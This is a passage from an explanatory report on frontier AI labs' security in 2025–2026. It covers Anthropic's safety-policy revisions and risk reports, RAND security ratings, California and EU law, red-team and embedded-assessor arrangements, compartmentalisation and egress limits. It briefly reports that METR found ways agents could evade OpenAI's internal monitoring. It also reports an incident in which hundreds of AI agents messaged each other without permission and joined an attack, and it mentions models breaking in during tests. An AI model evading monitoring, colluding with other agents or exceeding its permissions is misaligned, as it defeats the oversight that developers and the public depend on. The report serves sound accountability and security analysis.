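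In July 2026 Anthropic also narrowed the definition of dramatically faster research in the bottom row. If AI tools greatly speed up its researchers but overall progress stays steady, that will not count as crossing the threshold. Anthropic said it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which is a reasonable aim, but under the narrower definition the strictest recommendations may apply later than under the old one.

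About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but does not judge the results. Employees can also check the company's public risk reports against the full versions. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance had a right to the full reports. Anthropic now only has to give them to 200 employees, because it wants fewer people to see the most sensitive details. As a result, fewer people can notice a misleading omission in the public versions.

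### The August 2026 risk report

Version 3 requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic published its second on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In the report, Anthropic conceded that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Its safeguards still did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new combinations of zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic said that no frontier developer, itself included, was secure enough, and that it was investing heavily to fix this.

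In May 2025 Anthropic argued that the dangers addressed by ASL-3 did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. Fifteen months later it treated the same gap as a shortcoming. It may have changed its mind because its newer models are far more capable than Opus 4. If so, the exception in the original footnote could have been right at the time, but Anthropic kept it while the models improved.

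The report also revealed a failure in the other half of ASL-3, the measures against misuse. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations with the models. The gap began in the month the standard took effect, and Anthropic took eleven months to notice it, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The gap exposed no weights, but it shows that a company can sincerely but mistakenly announce that it has met a standard.

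Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about this if the company had not disclosed it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) had expected at least as many mistakes but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. A lab with worse security may look better if it publishes less.

### What other labs have promised

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets a "High" security standard and promises to define a stricter "Critical" one later. AI Lab Watch called the High standard sensible but so vague that outsiders could hardly tell whether OpenAI met it, since the company doesn't say which attackers it intends to stop. The newsletter said the standard sounded like SL2 or slightly better. OpenAI also promised to publish summaries of its security audits, but AI Lab Watch said it had ignored similar commitments before.

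In August 2026, OpenAI was still planning to rewrite the framework, although it already had early signs that a model was near the Critical threshold. A lab that waits this long to define its strictest standard has to write it when a model is nearly ready and a demanding standard would cause the longest delay.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels between SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do. It recommends roughly SL4 once AI can do AI research with hardly any human involvement, and SL3 slightly before that. These levels are easier to test than OpenAI's wording because RAND specifies which attackers each one should stop. But Google repeatedly calls them recommendations, and AI Lab Watch saw no detail on how Google would reach them and no way to hold the company to them.

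In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta says it will stop developing any model that falls into the framework's most dangerous category, limit access to a few experts, and protect the model from theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The commercial condition allows Meta to decide that a control costs too much.

In a risk management framework published in August 2025, xAI said its security was good enough to stop a motivated non-state attacker from stealing critical information about its models. The same month, it accused its former engineer Xuechen Li of copying confidential files. The two statements don't strictly conflict, since the security claim may have been about outsiders, but a reader could easily think the claim also covered a lone employee.

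OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all wrote conditions about competitors into their 2025 policies. OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to confirm this rigorously first, announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. Google said its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. Anthropic said it might lower its requirements too, and would then press the US government to act.

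These conditions make sense if one lab's restraint does little good on its own. They also make the promises hard to rely on, because a lab can rarely tell how secure its rivals are and may assume the worst. AI Lab Watch observed that a company can't easily prove its security level even when it wants to.

The newsletter also argued that SL3 or SL4 would be far too weak for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It said a lab would need at least a couple of years to prepare for SL5 unless it accepted prohibitive costs, so it should start long before it needs that protection. RAND similarly concluded in 2024 that sufficient security would take investment "well beyond what the default trajectory appears to be".

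### The December 2026 ratings

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 on RAND's scale, the level meant to stop criminals but not states. The newspaper attributed the rating to two people familiar with the security assessments.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", which she called well below what they need against a country like China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought the labs' security spending did not match their own statements about risk and said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more" (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

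Rosen wanted the labs to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can see. According to the report, these measures could slow model development. She also argued that the government should help, because labs would benefit from classified assessments of the threats against them.

Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious limitation, because the difference between SL2 and SL3 depends largely on things outsiders can't see, such as how many people can reach the weights and whether anyone reviews the logs. An assessor working from interviews and public documents might miss good controls or exceptions that managers have granted, so the true level could be higher or lower than the assessed one.

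Rosen's statement supports the rating but may not be independent evidence, since she could have relied on some of the same information. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. The phrase "at or just below" is applied to two companies together, so it doesn't show which of them, if either, is stronger.

The evidence that the labs are vulnerable to states is much stronger than the evidence for the exact rating. Anthropic had conceded this weakness in August, and a company has little reason to exaggerate it. Anthropic might even receive this rating, just short of SL3, for doing exactly what ASL-3 requires. Both standards aim to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, but RAND's SL3 also covers an insider with real access, which ASL-3 does not.

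### Earlier estimates

People have rated the labs with very different amounts of access.

| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate | What they could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI | June 2024 | "Pitiful" security at some labs, in The Washington Times' summary | Conversations with insiders at several labs |
| Thiergart | May 2025 | Most frontier labs between SL2 and SL3 | Not public; a personal estimate |
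| Google, on Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | In line with SL2 | Its own systems |
| Anthropic | August 2026 | Not good enough against sophisticated insiders and advanced state attacks | Its own systems |
| RAND, according to Anthropic | December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Not Anthropic's internal systems |

Gladstone also examined the data centers where models run. TIME reported its conclusion under the headline *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. That finding limits any lab's security rating, because a lab with perfect control over its own staff and software can still lose model weights through a data center owned by another company.

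These estimates suggest at most a small improvement since 2024, and even that is uncertain because no one has rated the same lab twice with the same access. Someone who talks mainly to worried insiders will probably rate a lab lower than someone who reads its list of controls. Two of the estimates come from the companies themselves, which know the most about their systems. Neither company gave itself a good rating, although companies have the most to gain from one.

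According to all the estimates, frontier labs can't reliably keep out a determined state. The estimates differ mainly on whether the labs can stop well-organised criminals and dishonest employees, and an assessor would need inside access to settle that.

### Legal duties

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by accurately describing modest protections.

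The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a false statement about how a company is following its framework. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. But the law counts the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a spy copied a model and used it quietly, this rule would not require the company to report the theft.

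The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and the buildings that house them. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety and security chapter must state which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and non-state outsiders. The code also calls for background checks on people who could access unreleased model weights.

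Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory should tell the EU's AI Office about a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it. This duty is much broader than California's. It is also hard to reconcile with ASL-3, though Anthropic could argue that it plans for most insiders and excludes only those with access to the systems that hold the weights.

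Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models. But neither California nor the EU requires a regulator to test a lab's protections regularly by attacking its systems. Officials mostly check what companies tell them, as outsiders did before these laws, though companies now face penalties for lying.

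### Whether written standards change priorities

The strongest evidence that a written standard can change a lab's work comes from Anthropic's preparations to release Opus 4 in May 2025. Its policy required ASL-3 to be in place before the release. The company said that building egress limits forced it to find out how data left its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to intrusions. A lab with models this valuable would probably have built many of the same controls eventually, but the deadline gave the security team a reason to ask other teams for their time. Anthropic says it wants the public security goals in version 3 of the policy to have the same effect, because security work can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities.

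Anthropic also changed its standards when they required the most difficult protections. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers shortly before it had to meet that standard, and it turned protection against states from a commitment into a recommendation as its models became more capable. Each change had a plausible reason, and a company should be able to correct a mistaken rule. But both changes made the policy easier to satisfy, and a company that corrects its rules honestly should sometimes find that a correction makes them harder to satisfy.

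Critics could spot these changes because Anthropic's commitments had been specific. OpenAI has less need to revise its High standard, since almost any respectable level of security could satisfy it. Judging labs by their number of revisions would therefore penalise those that make the clearest commitments.

Anthropic and OpenAI received the same security rating in December, so the ratings provide no evidence that Anthropic's more precise standard has produced much better security. A large benefit from detailed promises should have given Anthropic a higher rating, but the scale is too coarse to show a small one, and two anonymous sources are limited evidence. Customers, investors and the fear of losing a lead may influence both companies more than their policies do.

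It would be more convincing if a lab delayed a valuable release because it had not met its own security standard. OpenAI's training pause in August 2026 came close, because the framework's Critical threshold was one of the reasons for it. But the pause came so soon after the Hugging Face incident that OpenAI might well have paused without any framework.

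## Red teams and assessors with insider access

Outside assessors have to guess at much of a lab's security, but a red team with insider access can test it by trying to breach it.

### How labs test their own defences

These tests follow a similar pattern across the technology industry. The head of security usually commissions them and agrees written rules with the testers on what access they start with, which systems they may attack, what they must leave alone and when they have to stop. Few staff know about the test in advance, because the company also wants to learn whether its defenders notice. Afterwards the testers report to the security team, which passes each weakness to the team that runs the affected system.

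Security competes with research most directly when engineers have to fix the problems a red team finds. Those engineers usually answer to a research or product manager who wants them to do other work. A company that takes its red team seriously therefore sets deadlines for fixes, repeats the test afterwards and tells senior leaders which fixes are late.

According to OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025), an outside security company, SpecterOps, continuously simulates attacks on OpenAI's corporate, cloud and production systems. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it expected ASL-3 security to include periodic, independent tests by expert red-teamers. Anthropic's better-known Frontier Red Team instead studies what models can do. Google wrote in 2023 that its red team imitates many kinds of attacker, from foreign states to malicious insiders.

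Of these three descriptions, only Google's mentions insiders. None includes the red team's findings, the executive it reports to or the time repairs take. OpenAI's also doesn't specify whether SpecterOps starts with an employee's account or has to break in first. Labs have a good reason to keep their findings secret, since a list of unrepaired weaknesses would help an attacker. But the reporting line and average repair time would help an attacker very little, and outsiders could learn more about a lab's culture from them than from the existence of a red team.

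### Hacktron and Cathedral

In July 2026 researchers from the security start-up Hacktron tested OpenAI's security, without being commissioned by OpenAI, and reached its monorepo in under 72 hours. They proposed one harmless change to the code to prove they had got in, and then stopped. They thought the employee's account might also have given them access to Slack messages and emails, but they did not test how much further they could go. Plumb writes that about 14 hours after the researchers first reported the problem, OpenAI confirmed that it had fixed its part.

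OpenAI and Hacktron had not agreed any rules, so Hacktron's researchers set their own limits. That makes the security chief's initial annoyance easier to understand. The repair took only fourteen hours, but it closed only the way in. Limiting what an intruder can open with an employee's account would take much longer and would inconvenience OpenAI's own researchers, so whether OpenAI does this is a better test of its priorities.

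By then SpecterOps had been attacking OpenAI's systems for at least 16 months, if the arrangement announced in March 2025 was still running. Outsiders can't tell whether SpecterOps missed the weakness, whether the weakness was too new for it to find, or whether it reported the weakness and OpenAI put off the repair. The last possibility would support the employees who complained about the company's priorities.

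On 6 November OpenAI announced that Hacktron would test the connections between its systems and other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron had embarrassed OpenAI three months earlier, and the decision to hire it suggests that OpenAI's leaders took its findings seriously. Being hired may also make Hacktron less free to talk about what it finds next.

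Four days earlier, OpenAI had announced the security sprint in which the firm Cathedral will act as its red team. A sprint can ease the usual lack of time for repairs, because managers free engineers from other work to make them. Coverage of the two announcements gives no terms for either firm, such as what the testers start with, what they may touch, who receives their findings and who has to act on them.

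### Three-week tests at Anthropic and OpenAI

Much more is public about two tests of the systems that labs use to monitor their own AI agents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, took part in both. Its researcher David Rein spent three weeks at Anthropic in early 2026, an arrangement METR described that March (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave him substantial access to the relevant systems, and its staff answered his questions throughout. He wrote a 26-page report for the company, and some of his METR colleagues received a redacted version.

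Rein found several new weaknesses, but none seriously undermined Anthropic's main published claims about the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic fixed one weakness in less than a day and had fixed others by the time METR announced the test. Rein knew things about the monitoring system that the models usually did not, so his success doesn't mean a model could have done the same.

METR published more of the findings in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a wider study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which non-public information could appear in the public report.

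Rein worked on the OpenAI test with Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research from 21 July to 11 August. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes their access to the company's code, internal documents and monitoring system settings, and their interviews with about a dozen researchers and engineers. The two gave OpenAI's researchers and security staff a 61-page report, and METR published a short account in October.

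METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring, including several ways agents could have avoided it. Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had since fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that METR had not checked this. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, also published in October, OpenAI said it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

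Anthropic was repairing weaknesses in March, before its models' first known break-in in April, while the test at OpenAI began on the day the company disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. But this comparison makes Anthropic look better than it should. Anthropic commissioned a good test and acted on it promptly, but the test covered part of its internal monitoring. The break-ins happened in tests run by Irregular, the outside firm, and nobody had asked Rein to examine those.

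### Six days at OpenAI after the July incident

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate the Hugging Face incident. Two METR staff members and Redwood's chief scientist worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they took no payment and that OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, along with unusually generous use of its models to analyse the transcripts quickly. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages without permission and that about 700 of these joined the attack.

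OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the investigators' report, except the general terms of the work. The investigators could tell readers if OpenAI removed something important to their conclusions, and they wrote that it had not, except where noted. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. A company that suggests changes to tone has some influence over how bad its incident sounds, though the investigators deserve credit for disclosing this.

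The investigation's limited scope mattered more than the redactions. It excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. The investigators also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they could not check it. They had excellent access to what the agents did, but could not investigate why staff had let the tests continue.

### Terms for embedded assessors

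Before 2026, outside testers mostly received a model shortly before its release. OpenAI, for example, has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models deceive their developers, had an interest in this conclusion because it was trying to become an embedded assessor. The argument is still sound, because some of the most important weaknesses are in the procedures around a model, which a tester who receives only the model can't see.

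In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside assessors continuing access like an employee's. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. The arrangements that followed were quite different.

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) commits METR to publishing its risk assessment results. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require narrow redactions.

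On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo, METR, Transluce (a non-profit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Mowshowitz (2026) collects the details of each assignment in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

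| Assessor and lab | What they examine | Team and time | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Six people, continuing | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people, four months | OpenAI approves in advance which staff they may freely talk to |
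| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, then probably its monitoring | Not stated | The first assessment covers one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception | Six weeks from early December | They can't publish results on unreleased models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Not stated | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

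Transluce has published the fullest terms for insider access, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Under these terms, OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff, can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest, and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

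The agreement is stronger on who receives the findings. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has the authority to delay a release, will get the unredacted report, including material the public can't see. Transluce can also take disputes over access or publication directly to the committee. However, the agreement does not require anyone to act on the findings.

Apollo's terms deal mainly with what its team learns from conversation. Under the conditions Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its own limits essential.

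Critics were disappointed by the limits on the assessors' access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors and that they could ask to speak to more employees.

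The rule on conversations could greatly affect security culture. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. A researcher who thinks her manager has ignored a serious weakness therefore can't raise it with Apollo's team in confidence, and she might not want to raise it openly, particularly after the disputed dismissals of October. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control who discusses its secrets with outsiders, but the rule makes it harder for assessors to hear the sort of warning that staff gave before July.

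### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

The first large report produced with close access to Anthropic shows how much redactions can matter. From August to October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of two and a half people working full time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

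METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, and said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them.

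British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, declined to give their committee the missing evidence. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

The evidence is kept secret for the same reason that labs compartmentalise their research. A public report full of algorithmic insights would make spying easier. A regulator or a parliamentary committee could perhaps read the evidence in private, but every additional reader might leak it. Anthropic also said that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, so nobody has yet seen what happens when METR wants to publish a finding that Anthropic thinks is wrong.

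### Independence

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it worked from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant with ties like these would often have to withdraw from an audit.

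He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but the protection against a veto doesn't answer his main objection. Amodei had compared embedded assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings, whereas the labs admitted METR voluntarily and could presumably end its access.

Money is probably a smaller problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic or OpenAI for this work, though it acknowledges that labs have given it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need labs' fees to survive. It does need their cooperation, because it could do little of its work if no frontier lab gave it access.

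Other assessors may have closer commercial ties. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work for OpenAI, though he also cited a report that Goodfire had turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion. Anthropic has chosen the consulting company Accenture as another embedded assessor, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system. Accenture earns money by helping businesses use AI, so it may have more to lose than METR by offending a lab.

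Assessors can be a security risk themselves, so a lab that admits four organisations has to trust all four to be careful. METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen one of its digital keys in March and searched its systems for weaknesses in May. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it regarded both incidents as near misses. To limit the damage from a leak, METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they use codenames when they discuss it.

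### Whether the testing changes priorities

Testing leads labs to repair weaknesses, sometimes within a day. But a repair that takes an engineer a few hours barely interferes with research, so even a lab that always put speed first would make it.

OpenAI's wider monitoring is a more time-consuming change. It came after Rein and Kaufman's test but was mainly a response to the Hugging Face incident. Rein and Kaufman worked in the weeks after the incident and noted that OpenAI was already changing the system. Their report may still have shown OpenAI what to improve.

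A test could have that effect before an incident if leaders paid attention to it. Once a red team has reached confidential files, the security chief can show the research director how far a person with an ordinary account got, which makes a leak much harder to dismiss as only a possibility. Anthropic's test in March may have had this effect on a small scale.

There is little evidence about theft. The embedded assessors mainly study how models behave and whether the lab would notice misbehaviour. None of their published assignments was to test whether a dishonest engineer could steal the model weights. SpecterOps, Hacktron and Cathedral do work closer to that, but their findings and terms are the least public. The embedded programmes are therefore unlikely to establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic have reached SL3, which depends partly on whether they could stop theft by staff.

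The published terms don't allow any assessor to stop a training run or a release. Transluce can take its findings to a committee that could stop one, and the others can warn the public within the limits of their agreements. The lab's leaders still decide whether a warning delays anything.

A lab could give much better evidence of its priorities without helping an attacker. After each insider test, it could publish how many serious weaknesses the team found, how many the lab repaired by the deadline, and whether it delayed any run or release to make a repair. Assessors already inside the lab could check the figures.

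## Restricting what staff can see and move

A red team can find out what someone could reach starting from an ordinary employee's account. Reducing that access usually means removing permissions that honest researchers use, and labs have tried several ways of doing it.

### Tenting at OpenAI

OpenAI calls its version of compartmentalisation "tenting". It clears particular employees for a sensitive project and tries to keep the details from everyone else. OpenAI developed o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering. According to a July 2025 *Financial Times* report, summarised in McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only cleared employees could discuss o1 in shared parts of the office during its development.

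Some staff struggled to do their jobs under these rules. One of the newspaper's sources complained that "you either had everything or nothing". A researcher who needed a single result from a restricted project presumably had to get clearance for the whole project or do without. OpenAI later refined the rules but kept the principle.

It is hard to tell how well the tent worked. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model the following January. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and tightened its security further. But distillation requires only the answers that OpenAI sells to its customers, so restricting what staff can see would not prevent it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the concept of a reasoning model as an insight that outsiders can easily notice and copy.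 A tent can protect such an idea until release but not much longer, though a few months may matter a lot in a close race.

An AI assistant that searches all of a company's files may also answer a question with material that the person asking isn't cleared to see. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier labs are increasingly worried about this.

According to the July 2025 report, OpenAI also kept its most sensitive technology on offline computers and adopted a "deny-by-default" rule, under which no system can reach an outside network without explicit approval. Working on an offline computer is a considerable nuisance because researchers have to switch machines to download a software package or look something up. Deny-by-default is probably less disruptive, since a connection that many people need requires approval only once. The rule did not prevent the Hugging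 Face incident a year later.

### Meta's closed building

Meta has a building in Menlo Park that staff from outside its Superintelligence Lab can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit it, Constantin reports, citing the *Financial Times*. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and set aside "tented spaces" in its offices.

Unlike a rule about conversations, a closed building lets the people inside talk without first checking who is listening, so the lab's own researchers lose little. Colleagues elsewhere in the company lose more, because they no longer hear about the work over lunch and may duplicate it. Applying the access rule to senior vice-presidents is also a good sign, because executives often get exceptions.

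But limiting who can enter a building doesn't stop an employee elsewhere from reading the lab's files if her account allows it. Public reports about Meta's building don't cover its computer permissions, or give evidence of whether the building has prevented a leak or slowed any work.

### Anthropic's approvals and approved software

Anthropic has published more about how its restrictions work. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main controls behind ASL-3.

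Under two-party authorisation, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and wait for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires after a limited time. A thief who takes over one account still needs another person's approval, and the security team has less activity to monitor.

Requiring approvals makes researchers wait. If an approval takes ten minutes and a researcher needs two a day, she waits for less than two hours a week, and she can do something else in the meantime. The wait could be much longer at night or during a deadline. The approvers are the weak point, because someone who receives twenty requests a day will probably stop reading the reasons. The control will then do little to stop a dishonest colleague with a plausible story.

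Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose a stricter version. Their draft comes from a non-profit task force that wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to it. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two people would have to be a specially vetted custodian. The lab could also split a cryptographic key between them, so that neither could act alone even by tampering with the approval software.

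Anthropic also lets only approved programs run on its employees' devices, which it says blocks less sophisticated malicious software. A researcher who wants to try a new tool has to get it approved first, and Anthropic has not said how long that takes.

Thiergart and colleagues propose much stricter rules for what they call weight enclaves, the isolated systems that hold protected models. They would ban interactive coding there and require the lab to test and sign all code before it runs. Researchers often find a bug by changing one line and running the program again, so this rule could turn a few minutes' work into a day's. To limit the slowdown, the draft allows looser rules outside the enclaves, where AI models could run experiments in confined environments without full human review of the code.

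Change management, the third of Anthropic's controls, covers edits to the code repositories that hold weights and security systems. Some edits need additional reviewers, every edit carries a cryptographic signature, and a named team owns each critical part. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine edits. The company says the arrangement works "without significantly reducing engineering velocity". That is plausible, because the strictest rules apply to only part of the code, but Anthropic gave no figures and had an obvious interest in making the claim. Using a model as a reviewer also creates a new weakness, because attackers may write code specifically to deceive it, as Thiergart and colleagues warn.

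In May 2025 Anthropic was still working to reduce the number of exceptions to its controls. An exception spares someone a delay but leaves a gap in the controls, so they may slow researchers more once Anthropic closes those gaps than they did at first.

### How an egress limit buys time

An egress limit relies on weights being much larger than most of what researchers need to send out. Transfer time is the file size divided by the permitted speed. The table assumes a model with 2 terabytes of weights.

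| Limit on outgoing data | 2 terabytes of weights | 100 gigabytes of experimental data | 1-gigabyte research export | 10-kilobyte note about an idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | 2.3 days | 2.8 hours | 1.7 minutes | 0.001 seconds |
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes | 0.01 seconds |
| 0.1 megabytes a second | 231 days | 12 days | 2.8 hours | 0.1 seconds |

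Suppose a lab's weights total 2 terabytes and its security team needs five days to notice a theft and cut the connection. At 10 megabytes a second, the thief finishes in less than half that time. At 1 megabyte a second, he has only about a fifth of the weights when the team stops him, which is probably of little use. The fastest limit that still protects the lab is 2 terabytes divided by five days, or about 4.6 megabytes a second. If the team could catch a theft within one day, the lab could allow 23 megabytes a second. Detecting theft sooner therefore lets a lab give researchers a faster connection with no loss of security.

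A tighter limit delays all the researchers, because they share it. At 1 megabyte a second, only 86 gigabytes can leave the enclave in a day. If 100 researchers each want to export a gigabyte, the last one waits 28 hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping data-heavy work inside the enclave and condensing the results before export, for example by sending totals instead of raw data. Researchers then have to decide in advance what they will need, which is difficult in exploratory work.

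A careful thief would use only part of the connection to avoid notice. At a tenth of a 1-megabyte limit, the theft would take 231 days, and the lab might well have a better model by then. The thief could also shrink the weights first. A copy a quarter of the size, perhaps a little less capable, would take under six days at full speed. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so the lab still has to control its doors.

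Egress limits fail if the lab has to send out nearly as much data as the weights contain. A lab that sends customers a billion 2-kilobyte answers a day sends out 2 terabytes. The limits are therefore easier to apply to an unreleased model that only the lab's staff use. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs, and they have not yet settled what the limits should be.

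For some labs, the biggest drawback would be the effect on training. The draft confines each weight enclave to one site and forbids network connections between enclaves, so any transfer that exceeds the limit has to go on encrypted drives. Training one model across several data centres requires them to exchange large amounts of data frequently. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may become infeasible and offer a speculative alternative, in which sites synchronise once a day by physically moving drives.

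In 2025, Anthropic expected to lower its egress limits over time and saw them partly as preparation for moving model weights onto networks with no outside connection.

### Why ideas escape the same limits

These restrictions do little to protect algorithmic insights. Even under the strictest limit, a short description of an idea can get out in a tenth of a second, as the last column of the table shows. Two-party authorisation doesn't help either, because someone who already knows the idea doesn't need to open a file. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human contact, and thought even amateurs could get secrets from former employees.

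Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the drawback of compartmentalisation with an imaginary researcher, Dr Chen. She prepares training data and needs to know how another team's secret training recipe responds to different mixtures of data.

| Security level for insights | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What a thief gets by taking over her account |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments or basic security | A colleague posts the whole recipe in a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The whole recipe |
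| 1 | She reads the whole recipe in the other team's files | The whole recipe, and other teams' secrets |
| 2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
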